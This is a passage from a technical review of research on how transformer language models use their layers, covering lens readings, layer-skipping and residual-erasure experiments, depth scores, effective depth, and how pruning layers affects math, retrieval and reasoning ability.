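They also measured how far up the stack the right token first becomes the top prediction. For factual questions that Pythia 6.9B answered correctly, the averages were as follows:

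| Token | Layer, out of 32 |
|---|---|
| Only token of a one-token answer | 15 |
| First token of a three-token answer | 27 |
| Second token of a three-token answer | 20 |
| Third token of a three-token answer | 12 |

Gupta and colleagues conclude that easier predictions use fewer layers. But when the model predicts the third token, "City" in "New York City", it has already run all its layers at the earlier positions, and attention can reuse the results. The text so far also makes "City" easy to guess. The third token's low figure therefore doesn't mean that the model can recall the fact in 12 layers. The gap between one-token and longer answers disappeared when the model recalled a wrong fact, so it isn't a general property of long answers.

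The same problem affects Gupta and colleagues' comparison of parts of speech. In Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3 8B, determiners such as "the" first became the top prediction around layer 5 on average, while nouns, verbs and adjectives did so nearer layer 20. If the early layers rank "the" highly whatever the context, their top prediction will often match the final one by default when the final one is "the". Gupta and colleagues also recorded the layer from which a token stayed the top prediction, which makes accidental matches less likely, and found a similar ordering. This measure still doesn't show how many layers the model needed to rule out the alternatives.

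In both accounts, the first half of the stack gathers context and the second half increasingly settles the prediction. They differ on whether the early layers contain a prediction at all. Lad and colleagues find that these layers make little progress toward one, whereas Gupta and colleagues find candidates from the first layer on. Some of this disagreement comes from the instruments, because the logit lens and the tuned lens give opposite pictures of the early layers. A more substantial difference is that Gupta and colleagues treat depth as varying with the token. On their account, a model can settle on "the" and "Paris" at very different layers, and a single set of stage boundaries would hide this.

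### How firm the stages are

Lad and colleagues describe the boundaries between stages as approximate, since one layer may take part in several stages and individual tokens may follow different paths from the average. They call the four stages a framework in the abstract of their June 2025 preprint, but a hypothesis in the abstract of the published version, *Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (Lad, Lee and colleagues, 2025).

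Averaging over tokens can make a sharp process look gradual, or a varied one look uniform. Suppose half of all tokens settle on a prediction at layer 10 and the other half at layer 30. The average curve would fall in two steps, and their midpoint, layer 20, would describe neither group. If tokens settled at many different layers, the curve would fall smoothly even if every token switched abruptly.

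Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, question one of the main signs of detokenization, the declining share of attention that goes to the previous five tokens. They point out that later layers may be integrating context from further away, or from a wider set of tokens. The weights in each attention head add up to one, so less attention to nearby tokens means more attention to others. Some of that attention may go to the marker at the start of the text, which Gurnee and colleagues interpret as a way of switching a head off. In GPT-2 Medium, attending to this marker makes the typical head's output about 19 times smaller than attending to other tokens. The decline could therefore mean either that later layers gather context more widely or that they gather hardly any.

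Csordás and colleagues also note that the shift from attention to MLPs in Lad and colleagues' data is gradual, whereas their own interventions point to a sharper change around the middle of the model's layers.

*A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) divides the layers differently, using a three-stage scheme from Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues that begins with mixing information across tokens and ends with refining the prediction. The paper measures mixing by how evenly attention spreads over the earlier tokens, from 0 when one token gets all of it to 1 when every token gets the same share. Mixing often peaks in the early layers, but in Llama models it can also be high in the middle layers. Gathering context may therefore continue well into the layers that Lad and colleagues assign to feature engineering.

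The first and last stages have better support than the boundary between the two middle stages. Busigin and Pinter studied 12 models from eight families and showed by intervention that early layers join word pieces. In several groups of models, suppression neurons become dominant in the final layers. The evidence for a separate feature-engineering stage comes mainly from a weak probe and from lens readings that can miss information.

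### Layers that every behavior pays for

If the first layers convert tokens into internal features and the last ones convert features back into tokens, every behavior needs both conversions. The depth it needs is then roughly

depth needed = entry + middle + exit

and only the middle term reflects what is particular to the behavior. Suppose naming capitals needs 14 of a model's 32 layers and addition needs 20, with five layers for entry and three for exit. The totals make addition look about 1.4 times as deep as naming capitals. Without the shared eight layers, the figures are 12 and 6, so addition needs twice as many layers of its own. The difference between the two behaviors is six layers either way, which makes it a safer comparison than the ratio when the size of the overhead is unknown.

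The overhead also makes some deletion results uninformative. Deleting the first layer ruins the model's performance on both capitals and addition, which shows only that both tasks start from tokens.

Subtracting works only if both behaviors need the same number of layers for everything else, and the number needed to combine a word's tokens varies with the prompt. Busigin and Pinter's figures for Llama 2 7B are three layers for a word split into two tokens and seven for a word split into six. Results for a familiar country and a rare place name could therefore differ by up to four layers for reasons unrelated to recalling facts. Choosing key words with the same number of tokens would help, but the measurements come from ordinary words that the researchers split artificially, and names that are always split may behave differently.

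The number of layers needed to join word pieces also varies between models. Most current models, including Llama 2, encode the distance between tokens, commonly with the rotary method. The rotary models that Busigin and Pinter tested joined word pieces within one to five layers, while models that learn a separate vector for each position, as GPT-2 does, took five to ten. Older and newer models may therefore need different depths partly because they represent word order differently.

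The number of layers needed to convert the model's internal result into tokens depends on which repairs are allowed. A tuned-lens reading at layer 10 replaces all the later layers with one trained linear map, which does the conversion. If such a map is allowed, the conversion needs almost no layers. Without it, the model's own output step has to work on a vector from layer 10, and a wrong answer may mean only that the vector was in the wrong form.

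The later layers do more than convert an answer into output. In Gupta and colleagues' multiple-choice tests, the models had gathered the possible answers by about the middle of the stack but often switched between them in later layers. If those switches reflect real work on the question, the layers involved count toward the depth the behavior needs, even though the four-stage account would place them in prediction ensembling. An estimate that excluded the whole second half as overhead would then make hard questions seem to need no more depth than easy ones.

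## Tracing how far a skipped layer's effect spreads

A late layer may be helping compute an answer or only converting a finished answer into output. To tell the difference, Csordás and colleagues skipped one layer at a time and measured how much each later layer's contribution to the residual stream changed. These contributions should change if later layers build on the skipped layer's result, but stay nearly the same if the skipped layer only adjusts the prediction.

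The experiments covered several sizes of Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3, as well as OLMo 2. The most detailed results come from the 80-layer Llama 3.1 70B on GSM8K, a set of math word problems.

### Measuring the effect on later layers

As before, hₗ is the vector entering layer l in the intact model, so the layer adds hₗ₊₁ − hₗ. Let h′ₗ be the vector entering it in a run that skips layer s. The effect of s on l is

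‖(hₗ₊₁ − hₗ) − (h′ₗ₊₁ − h′ₗ)‖ / ‖hₗ₊₁ − hₗ‖

Suppose layer 20 normally adds (3, 4), a vector of length 5, but adds (3, 1) in a run that skips layer 10. The two contributions differ by (0, 3), which has length 3, so the effect is 3/5, or 0.6. An effect of zero would mean that layer 20 adds the same vector in both runs.

Skipping layer 10 may change layer 20's output even if layer 20 never uses layer 10's output directly, because the skip also changes the output of layer 11, then layer 12, and so on. To measure only the direct effect, Csordás and colleagues removed layer 10's contribution from the input to one later layer and left everything else as it was.

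Another variant tests whether a layer's output at earlier tokens affects later ones. The researchers chose a point in the text, skipped layer s up to that point and measured the effects only after it. For example, in "The capital of France is", they could skip layer 10 at the first four words and look for changes at "is". Layer 10 still runs at "is", so any change there must have arrived through attention to the earlier words.

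They also measured how much the model's output changed, taking the length of the difference between the two lists of probabilities. If "Paris" falls from 90% to 60% and "Rome" rises from 10% to 40%, the change is √(0.3² + 0.3²), or about 0.42.

The plots show the largest effect over many prompts and positions, so a low maximum is strong evidence that a layer matters little on that kind of text. A single unusual token can produce a high maximum, which makes it weaker evidence that the layer is important.

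### Late layers that work on the current token

When Csordás and colleagues skipped a layer in the first half of Llama 3.1 70B, much of the later computation changed. Skipping one in the second half had little effect on what other layers added, and hardly any on the predictions for later tokens. Yet the same late layers mattered a good deal when the researchers skipped them at every position, including the one making the prediction. They concluded that these layers make important but mostly independent adjustments to the probabilities of the current token. The 8B and 405B versions showed the same contrast between the two halves.

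Part of the decline comes from the architecture. Nothing after the last layer can move its output to another position, so its effect on later tokens is zero in any model. The layers just before it have only a few attention sublayers after them that can move their output. But this can't explain a drop near the middle, since 39 layers follow layer 41 and all of them could use its output.

Relative to the residual stream, the layers' contributions fell sharply near the middle of the model and recovered only in the last few layers. Late layers may therefore affect each other weakly partly because their contributions are small, regardless of what they compute.

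Qwen 3 32B didn't fit the pattern. Its early layers seemed to work independently, and information began to move between tokens only at around layer 40. From that point on, all the earlier computation mattered. A single layer collected most of what the earlier layers had produced, so an experimenter who skipped an early layer and checked only the next few might see little effect.

The method also works on protein models. *From Words to Amino Acids* (Siji, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues, 2026) applied it to 26 of them from seven families. Many of these models fill in hidden amino acids instead of predicting the next one, so the researchers skipped layers at some positions and measured the effects at hidden positions where they had skipped nothing. Late layers mostly had weak effects, but in ESM3 the layers with the weakest effects were early ones.

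### Erasing a token's vector

Residual erasure tests how late in the layers the model still needs the information at a particular token. The experimenter replaces that token's vector at one layer with an average vector for the layer, leaves the other tokens alone, and measures how much the answer's probabilities change. If erasing "France" at layer 10 ruins the answer but erasing it at layer 40 has no effect, then by layer 40 the model has either moved the information it needs to another position or finished using it.

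Csordás and colleagues used this to look for arithmetic done in stages. To work out 5 + 7 − 3 from left to right, a model has to add the first two numbers before it subtracts the third. If information about the 3 stays at its own token until then, erasing the 3 should matter up to a higher layer than erasing the 5 or the 7. In the Llama models, however, all the tokens in an arithmetic problem stayed about equally important until the middle layers. The results were less clear for questions that required two facts, but there was still no sign that computation in the second half of the layers helped the answer.

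This is evidence against one way of working in stages, but not against all of them. A model could copy all three numbers to the final position by the middle of the stack, then add and subtract there. Erasing the numbers at their original positions after that point would make no difference, even though the calculation had barely started. But a long calculation of this kind is less likely, because each step would have to use the result of the one before, and late layers have only weak effects on each other.

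### The depth score

To compare many problems at once, Csordás and colleagues reduced the effects to a single number, the depth score:

d = Σ l · eₗ / Σ eₘ

Here eₗ is the importance of layer l, for instance its average effect on all later layers at later answer tokens. Both sums run over all layers. The score is the average layer number, weighted by importance.

Take a model with four layers. The table gives the score for five possible patterns of importance.

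| Importance of layers 1, 2, 3 and 4 | Depth score |
|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | 1.8 |
| 0.6, 0.3, 0.2, 0.5 | 2.4 |
| 1.2, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 | 1.8 |
| 0, 0.4, 0.4, 0 | 2.5 |
| 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 | 2.5 |

The score measures the average position of the layers, weighted by their importance, not the number of layers used. Making only the last layer more important raises the score from 1.8 to 2.4, but doubling the importance of every layer leaves it at 1.8. A four-layer model scores 2.5 whether it relies equally on all its layers or only on the middle two.

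Csordás and colleagues computed the score on MATH, a set of competition problems sorted by difficulty, and on MQuAKE, whose questions require a known number of linked facts, or hops. For example, "What is the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands?" requires two hops. If models used deeper layers for harder problems, the score should rise with the difficulty level and the number of hops. It didn't rise with either one in the Llama or the Qwen models. They concluded that the models apply a fixed amount of computation however complex the problem is.

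They used 20 random examples for each level, which is enough to reveal a large shift but perhaps not a small one. The difficulty levels in MATH also apply to whole problems, so a hard problem may need a longer solution in which no single token is harder to produce than those in an easy solution.

The number of hops is a better guide to the depth a question should need. If the question asks for the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, the model can't look up the capital until it has identified the country. But a model that associates the Eiffel Tower directly with Paris can answer without identifying France, so the extra hop need not raise its depth score.

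### Do larger or differently trained models use more depth?

Even if models don't use deeper layers for harder problems, a larger model might use its extra layers for a new kind of work. To test this, Csordás and colleagues compared Qwen 2.5 1.5B, which has 28 layers, with Qwen 2.5 14B, which has 48. For every pairing of a layer from one model with a layer from the other, they trained a linear map to predict the larger model's vector from the smaller one's, which took over 1,300 maps. If the larger model did work that the smaller one didn't, some of its layers should have been hard to predict from any layer of the smaller model.

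Layers at the same relative depth in the two models matched best, so layer 14 of 28 would correspond roughly to layer 24 of 48. The larger model appears to spread the same computation over more layers, in smaller steps. This result comes from a single pair of models, though, and a good overall match can hide a small difference that changes the model's answer.

The extra layers do seem to help with something. Among 132 models on a public leaderboard, those with more layers scored higher even after the researchers controlled for model width.

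Csordás and colleagues also trained two models from scratch on arithmetic, each with 244 million parameters. One was a standard transformer, and the other was MoEUT, which runs the same layers repeatedly. These models behaved differently, as residual erasure showed that later steps of a calculation used deeper layers. The effect was stronger in MoEUT, and also when the models learned to predict only the answers. The standard transformer trained to predict both questions and answers still left much of its second half unused. The researchers suspect that predicting the questions, which are essentially random, takes up capacity the model could have used for calculating.

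On multiplications and divisions longer than those in training, MoEUT got 36% right when it was also trained to predict the questions and 63% when it wasn't. The standard transformer got 41% and 48%, respectively. The conclusions about depth are only suggestive because they come from inspecting four examples by hand.

Fine-tuning Llama 3.2 3B on the same arithmetic had much less effect. The maximum effect of skipping later layers increased, but in individual examples the increase was limited to the last one or two tokens before the answer. With residual erasure, the numbers in the problem stopped mattering at about the same layer as before fine-tuning.

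Training can also raise the depth score. *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* compared ordinary models with ones that started shallow and gained copies of their middle layers during training. At 1.7 billion parameters, the grown models had higher depth scores on MATH and MQuAKE. On one reasoning task, the ordinary model came close to its final accuracy by layer 18, while the grown ones kept improving up to the last layer. *From Growing to Looping* (2026) also reports higher depth scores for models that reuse the same layers several times. The score can therefore change, so a fixed score doesn't explain the flat result across difficulty levels.

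A higher depth score doesn't always come with better reasoning. The grown models did better than the ordinary model on math word problems (16.1 and 18.6, compared with 13.8) and on a set of simple reasoning tasks. But LayerNorm Scaling, which was meant to make late layers more useful, raised the score on those simple tasks from 34.8 to 44.4 while lowering the depth score.

### Effective depth and its metrics

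Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, used three methods to estimate a model's effective depth. This is the layer up to which the model appears to build new results. After it, the model mainly refines its prediction.

- **Cosine similarity** compares what a layer adds with the residual stream. A negative value means that the layer partly erases what is there, and a positive one means that it strengthens it. The effective depth is where the average changes from negative to positive.
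- **Logit-lens divergence** is the KL divergence between a layer's prediction and the final one. The effective depth is where it falls below half of its maximum.
- **Logit-lens overlap** is the share of the final top five tokens that are already in a layer's top five. The effective depth is where it first exceeds 0.3.

Hu and colleagues applied these metrics to 12 models based on Qwen 2.5, with 28 to 64 layers. They used HellaSwag, GSM8K and AIME24, a high school math contest. The table gives the effective depth of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as a fraction of its 28 layers.

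| Metric | HellaSwag | GSM8K | AIME24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| Logit-lens divergence | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Logit-lens overlap | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

On HellaSwag, these fractions leave ten, two or one layers for refinement. Saying that the model "uses 64% of its depth" or "uses 96%" would be misleading without naming the metric, because the metrics measure different things. Cosine similarity shows where layers start to reinforce what the stream already contains, while the lens metrics show where applying the output step to the stream gives something like the final prediction. These points could be many layers apart.

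One of the metrics can also be badly wrong. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on reasoning text from DeepSeek-R1, logit-lens divergence put the effective depth at 0.75 on HellaSwag, 0.89 on AIME24 and 0.07 on GSM8K. The last figure implausibly suggests that the model finished building its results on GSM8K's math problems in its second layer. The likely cause is the rule for finding the halfway point. If the divergence over six layers were 10, 4, 9, 8, 3 and 0, the rule would place the halfway point at the second layer, even though the divergence rose again in the third. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their metrics are somewhat unstable.

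Effective depth grew roughly in proportion to the number of layers across model sizes. Measured by cosine similarity on HellaSwag, it was between 58% and 69% of the layers in the four instruction-tuned models. The lens metrics gave slightly higher fractions for larger models.

Training a model to write long chains of reasoning made little difference to how much depth it used. By cosine similarity on AIME24, the estimated depth used by each model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning was within one layer of the original model's. Hu and colleagues infer that such models reason better because they write out more steps, not because they do more within each step.

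They also conclude that harder tasks don't use more depth, though their figures are a little less clear. Measured by cosine similarity, the effective depth was greater on AIME24 than on HellaSwag in seven of the 12 models and the same in the other five. But AIME24 is also much harder than GSM8K, and its effective depth was greater than GSM8K's in three models, smaller in four and the same in five. Mathematical text may make the transition happen later, with no further delay for harder problems.

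### Family stories with one-word answers

Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), in *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?*, argued that the earlier tests had too little control over difficulty and averaged over too many tokens. They used short stories about families. In one story, Michael has a son, John, and John has a sister, Elizabeth. The story ends "Therefore, Elizabeth is Michael's", and the model has to continue with "daughter". The stories had two to ten relations, and the model had to give the answer in a single token, without writing out intermediate steps.

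They tested models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Phi, Qwen and Llama families with up to 14 billion parameters. Using the logit lens, they found that the models' predictions became family words about two-thirds of the way through the layers. In most of the smaller models, accuracy began to rise at the same layer regardless of story length. In four of the larger models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-4-Reasoning, it began to rise several layers earlier for short stories than for long ones.

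Part of this delay might come from lower accuracy, since a curve that ends at 20% takes longer to become visible than one that ends at 90%. But the total probability of all the family words also rose later for long stories, and that doesn't depend on getting the answer right. It still isn't clear that combining relations caused the delay, because longer stories also contain more text, which might by itself make the model predict a family word later.

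In a second experiment, Curth and colleagues traced when information moved between words. They changed one relation in a story, for example from "brother" to "father", so that the model gave a different answer. They then copied one vector from the run on the original story into the run on the changed one. If copying the vector at the changed word restores the original answer, either the information has not yet moved to other words or the model still retrieves it from the changed word later. If copying the vector at the final word restores it, the information needed for the answer has already reached that word.

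The recovery score measures how much of the original answer returns:

recovery = (patched margin − changed margin) / (original margin − changed margin)

The margin is the logit of the original answer minus the logit of the new one. If the margin is 3 in the original run, −1 in the changed run and 2 after copying a vector, the recovery is 3/4. The researchers set negative recovery scores to zero.

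In pretrained models, information generally left the changed word at an earlier layer when the story was longer, and on average it also reached the final word earlier. Curth and colleagues take this as a sign that models use more layers to combine information in longer stories, but a process that both starts and ends earlier doesn't necessarily take more layers. A repeat with more varied family relations supports their interpretation better, because only the start moved earlier.

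The main version of this experiment also has a weakness as a test of difficulty. Its original stories contained only brothers and sisters, and adding another sibling to a chain usually doesn't change the answer. A ten-relation story is therefore longer than a two-relation one but may not require more reasoning.

Curth and colleagues then trained GPT-2 and Pythia models on 1,000 stories, either by updating all the weights or by adding small trainable matrices (LoRA) to the attention parts only. With both methods, the models learned to solve new stories of the same lengths.

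| | LoRA on attention | All weights |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer appears later for longer stories | No | Yes, especially in larger models |
| Layers that move information between words | More for longer stories | More for longer stories, and many more overall |
| Stories longer than those in training | Accuracy holds up | Accuracy falls |
| General language ability | Kept | Lost |

The strongest evidence that models use more depth on harder problems therefore comes from models that could no longer do anything except the task they were trained on. It shows that a transformer can learn to use more layers on harder problems, but not that a general-purpose model does. Curth and colleagues suggest that the fully trained models failed on longer stories because they had learned to use all their layers on the lengths they knew, which left none for the extra length. The models may also simply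 have overfitted, since training repeated the same 1,000 stories 20 times and could change every weight.

By contrast, fine-tuning Llama 3.2 3B hardly changed how the model used its depth. Curth and colleagues used smaller models and a learning rate ten times as high, so their training probably disturbed the pretrained computation much more.

### What could reconcile the findings

Averaging over tokens could hide real differences. If a hard problem needs ten extra layers at only one token in 20, the average rises by just half a layer, which most of the metrics here would not detect. Gupta and colleagues found differences between tokens of about ten layers or more, with words like "the" reaching the top rank some 15 layers before nouns and verbs.

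Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, found a similar contrast within written solutions. They recorded the first layer at which a token's logit-lens prediction came close to the final one. In an answer from the 36-layer GPT-OSS-120B, words such as "and" and "is" often settled in fairly shallow layers, while tokens that followed a plus or equals sign settled late. The answer, "13", settled late when it first appeared and earlier when the model repeated it. Averaging over the whole solution would mix the few tokens that carry the calculation with all the words around them.

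Chen and colleagues also found that solutions with more late-settling tokens tended to be correct more often. The correlation averaged 0.69 over 32 combinations of models and tests, but individual values ranged from −0.66 to 0.98, and each one came from only five groups of solutions. These correlations are little evidence that harder problems produce more late-settling tokens. If they did, one might even expect a negative correlation, since models get hard problems wrong more often.

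Harder problems may also spread a model's work over more layers without shifting it later on average. After either kind of fine-tuning, the models of Curth and colleagues started moving information at an earlier layer and finished at a later one when stories were longer. A depth score can miss this change because it averages over layers. In the four-layer example, using the two middle layers and using all four both gave 2.5. The pretrained models mostly started earlier on longer stories, which could even lower the score. So Csordás and colleagues may be right that harder problems don't shift the work toward later layers, even if some models use more layers on them.

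The expected difference may also be small. A model can combine family relations in pairs, several pairs at a time. Ten relations then take four rounds and two take one, so if each round took one layer, the longest stories would need only three more layers than the shortest. Linked facts don't allow this shortcut, because each lookup needs the result of the one before. But even there, one extra layer per hop would be hard to detect with 20 examples in an 80-layer model.

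Finally, ordinary language modeling may leave few layers free to adapt. The models that Curth and colleagues trained with LoRA kept the early stage that joins pieces of words, and little information moved between words during that stage. The fully trained models lost that stage and used its layers for the stories. Likewise, the arithmetic models that didn't have to predict the questions used more of their depth.

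## Which abilities fail first when layers are removed

When Gromov and colleagues pruned layers from Llama 2 70B, its scores on math word problems fell immediately, while its MMLU scores held up at first. The order in which abilities fail seems to reflect how much depth each one needs, but it also depends on how the test awards points, which layers the experimenter removes and which model they are removed from.

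### Choosing an answer and writing one

Song, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, kept the questions the same and changed the scoring. They deleted each layer of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B in turn and tested the models on MMLU. With likelihood scoring, the model doesn't write anything. The experimenter computes how probable each listed answer is and takes the most probable one as the model's choice:

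choice = the answer a with the largest log P(a | question)

With generation, the model writes text until it reaches an answer, and the experimenter compares that answer with the correct one.

Suppose that after a deletion, the model has a 4% probability of writing "B" next, 1% or 2% for each of the other three letters, and 50% for "The". If B is correct, likelihood scoring gives full credit because B is the most probable of the four letters. In generation, the model would probably write "The" and would still have to give B as its answer later in the response.

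Only deleting the earliest layers did much damage when models were scored by likelihood, but deleting middle or deep layers also lowered scores substantially when models had to generate text. Song and colleagues conclude that likelihood scoring underestimates how fragile a pruned model is, and that reasoning and coherence over long texts depend on layers throughout the model.

Some of the contrast between likelihood scoring and generation may have simpler causes. Guessing scores about 25% under likelihood scoring but close to nothing in generation, so a model that starts at 65% can lose about 40 points under likelihood scoring and 65 in generation. A model that retains the answer but no longer gives it in the expected form also loses points in generation. Likelihood scoring is therefore better for testing whether the information is still there, and generation for testing whether the model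 can use it.

### Retrieval, knowledge and reasoning

Song and colleagues also compared tasks. The first three rows are for Llama 3.1 8B and the last is for Qwen3 8B.

| Task | Scoring | Largest drop from one deletion | Where |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the value that goes with a key | Likelihood | About 80 points | First few layers |
| HellaSwag (everyday scenes) | Likelihood | About 30 points | Early layers |
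| MathQA (multiple-choice math) | Likelihood | About 6 points | Early layers, with some damage in the middle |
| GSM8K (math word problems) | Generation | More than 50 points | Layers 6, 23 and 35 |

They conclude that retrieval and knowledge are concentrated in shallow layers, while reasoning relies on middle and deep ones. But the retrieval and everyday-knowledge tests were scored by likelihood, while GSM8K was scored on generated answers. No single deletion did much harm to MathQA, the only math test here scored by likelihood. The table therefore can't separate the effect of reasoning from the effect of having to generate an answer.

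Removing layers at either end of the stack also gives poor evidence about which abilities those layers support. Every task needs the first layers, so a collapse when they are removed doesn't show that they store knowledge. In layer 35, the last layer of Qwen3 8B, removing any one of certain attention heads lowered the GSM8K score by about 60 points. Song and colleagues call these "reasoning heads", but they might instead help produce output of any kind. A writing task that needs no reasoning could have tested this.

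The layers whose removal does the most damage also vary between models. In Llama 3.1 8B and a version of it trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, removing shallow and middle layers caused the largest drops on GSM8K. This is hard to reconcile with the general claim that reasoning relies heavily on deeper layers.

### Arithmetic and brackets

*On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) compared tasks that all require writing. The researchers deleted single layers from Qwen 2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, then tested the models on GSM8K, HumanEval+ (writing short Python programs) and XSUM (summarizing news articles). Deleting certain layers sharply lowered math and coding scores, but which layers had this effect varied with the model and the task. Summarization scores mostly held up, except where the deletion damaged the model's writing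 in general. Summaries are usually scored by their overlap with a reference, so a partly correct summary earns some credit, while a math solution with one wrong number may earn none.

Garbled text can't explain all of these drops, since Qwen and Llama still produced mostly normal text near their sharpest ones. In Mistral, deleting layer 24 made the output much more repetitive but didn't lower the scores, because the repetition came after a valid answer.

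To isolate arithmetic, the researchers used 200 problems such as "(7 + 5) − 6" and checked only whether the correct digit was the most probable first token of the answer. Deleting layers near the middle of Llama lowered accuracy substantially, even though the model didn't have to write out a solution. The layers that mattered here were largely the same ones that mattered on GSM8K.

A similar comparison used Qwen with seven of its 28 layers removed. In the bracket test, the model had to supply the missing final bracket in each of 200 Python expressions. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

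| Qwen 2.5 7B | Arithmetic, first token | Arithmetic, written answer | Missing bracket |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 96 | 80 | 85 |
| Seven layers removed | 37 | 22 | 40 |
| Removed, then fine-tuned | 74 | 59 | 49.5 |

Having to write the answer lowers the score by about 15 points in every row. The removal barely changed this gap, so it must have damaged the calculation itself. The bracket test supports Shrestha and colleagues' finding that deleting Qwen's layer 23 caused many more mismatched brackets in the programs the model wrote.

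They suggest that much of the drop in performance on GSM8K comes from arithmetic errors. To check, they sampled 100 wrong solutions from the intact Qwen and 100 from the pruned and fine-tuned one, and had GPT-5.6 Sol sort them. Solutions with faulty reasoning went from 67 to 66, while those with only a calculation error rose from 14 to 23.

The samples are the same size, but the pruned model makes many more mistakes overall. It solves 29.4% of the problems, compared with 89.4% for the intact model. Applying the sampled proportions to all the problems therefore changes the comparison.

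| Type of failure | Intact, % of all problems | Pruned and fine-tuned, % of all problems |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty reasoning only | 7 | 47 |
| Calculation error only | 1.5 | 16 |
| Both | 0.1 | 3.5 |
| Answer in the wrong form or not extracted | 2 | 4 |

Failures caused only by calculation errors grew about 11-fold, and those caused only by faulty reasoning grew about 7-fold. But faulty reasoning alone accounts for about two-thirds of the additional failures, so fixing only the arithmetic would leave most of the loss.

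### Layers that stay critical after further training

Nepal, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) asked in *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training* whether later training changes which layers matter for math. They used four versions each of Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B: the base model, one trained to follow instructions, one trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, and one trained by reinforcement learning. They deleted each layer in turn and tested the models on GSM8K and MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems.

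The critical layers were mostly the same in all four versions. They were layer 23 in Qwen and layers 15 and 18 in Llama. Deleting one of them could reduce accuracy by 60% to 80%. The pattern also held across the difficulty levels in MATH500. Nepal and colleagues conclude that pretraining establishes these layers and that later training builds on them.

In one of the paper's examples, Qwen without layer 23 chose the right steps for a word problem but made two arithmetic errors. The task was to find how many hours Joy needs to read 120 pages if she reads 8 pages in 20 minutes. Qwen correctly calculated that she reads 0.4 pages a minute and set up the division of 120 by 0.4. It then got 2,400 minutes instead of 300, and converted 2,400 minutes into 30 hours instead of 40.

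At layer 18 of Llama, removing the MLP alone did almost as much damage as removing the whole layer, while removing attention alone did little. At layer 23 of Qwen, both parts contributed to the damage.

Nepal and colleagues found no critical layers for TriviaQA, a set of factual questions. Excluding deletions at the ends of the stack that disrupted the model's language, the most harmful deletions reduced accuracy by only 10% to 30%. The researchers infer that math needs specialized layers and factual recall doesn't. But recall may be robust only because several layers supply the same fact, and it could still need many layers to find and use that fact. The scoring was also lenient, since an answer counted as correct if the right name appeared anywhere in it.

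A layer that is critical for math can also matter for other tasks. In Shrestha and colleagues' tests, deleting layer 23 of Qwen also caused bracket errors in code. The layer might do something that calculation and code both need, or its absence might disturb later layers that do. These experiments used zero ablation, so replacing the layer's output with its average would help show whether the damage comes from losing a constant that the layer normally adds.

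To explore what the critical layers do, Nepal and colleagues grouped the tokens of a long prompt by how similar their vectors were at each layer. The groups changed most around the critical layers on math text, but hardly changed on trivia. The researchers call this analysis exploratory because it used only one prompt per task. The trivia prompt also contained fewer kinds of tokens, which could by itself make the groups more stable.

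### Long solutions

Removing layers can hurt performance on competition math far more than on MMLU. In *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2025) removed layers from the 36-layer Qwen3 8B in order of Block Influence, starting with those that changed the direction of the residual stream least. MMLU scores fell gradually. Scores on AIME24, a set of 30 contest problems whose solutions can run to thousands of tokens, fell steeply after one deletion and were near zero once 10% of the layers were gone.

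Qwen3 8B still benefited from longer reasoning after pruning, but far from enough to make up for losing a second layer. Averaged over three ways of shortening the model, the version with one layer fewer scored 35% on AIME24 with 512 tokens of reasoning and 45% with 8,192. With two layers fewer, it scored 8% and 15%.

Many of the pruned models got stuck in loops. A solution counted as looping if it repeated the same string of 30 tokens at least ten times. The share of looping solutions rose from 10% in the intact Qwen3 8B to 40% after deleting one layer chosen by Block Influence and 100% after deleting two. Fine-tuning the pruned models on examples of reasoning almost eliminated the loops but didn't restore the scores, even with 10,000 examples, so repetition was not the only problem.

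The choice of layers matters here as well. After light fine-tuning on 1,000 examples, the best AIME24 score across five learning rates was 20% without layers 17 and 20, and 57% without layers 33 and 34. These scores are noisy because the test has only 30 problems, and removing layers 33 and 34 gave scores of 27% and 47% at the neighboring learning rates. Still, the results suggest that some two-layer cuts leave much of the model's long reasoning ability intact.

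Block Influence depends on the text used to compute it. In Qwen3 8B, the first three layers to remove are 20, 17 and 21 using books, but 2, 3 and 1 using competition math. The removal order hardly changes in Llama 3.1 8B. An ability may therefore seem fragile partly because the sample text made layers that ability needs look dispensable.

Wang and colleagues deleted each layer in turn and found that nearly every layer mattered for AIME24. Nepal and colleagues had found only a few critical layers for math, but they tested other models and mostly used shorter problems. Small errors that add up over thousands of tokens could explain part of the difference.

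### What further training restores

Shrestha and colleagues also tried to recover GSM8K performance after removing a quarter of the layers. They had each intact model write eight solutions to every problem in the GSM8K training set, then trained all the weights of the pruned model on about 54,000 of these solutions for two epochs.

| Model | Layers removed | Before training | Best after training | Intact |
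|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 of 32 | 0.9% | 51.5% | 79.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 7 of 28 | 2.1% | 65.2% | 89.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 8 of 32 | – | 11.3% | 46.1% |

Mistral's result may partly reflect poor training data, since only 42.6% of the solutions it learned from were correct. Llama and Qwen learned from solutions that were 86.0% and 94.3% correct, so incorrect solutions can't account for most of their shortfall.

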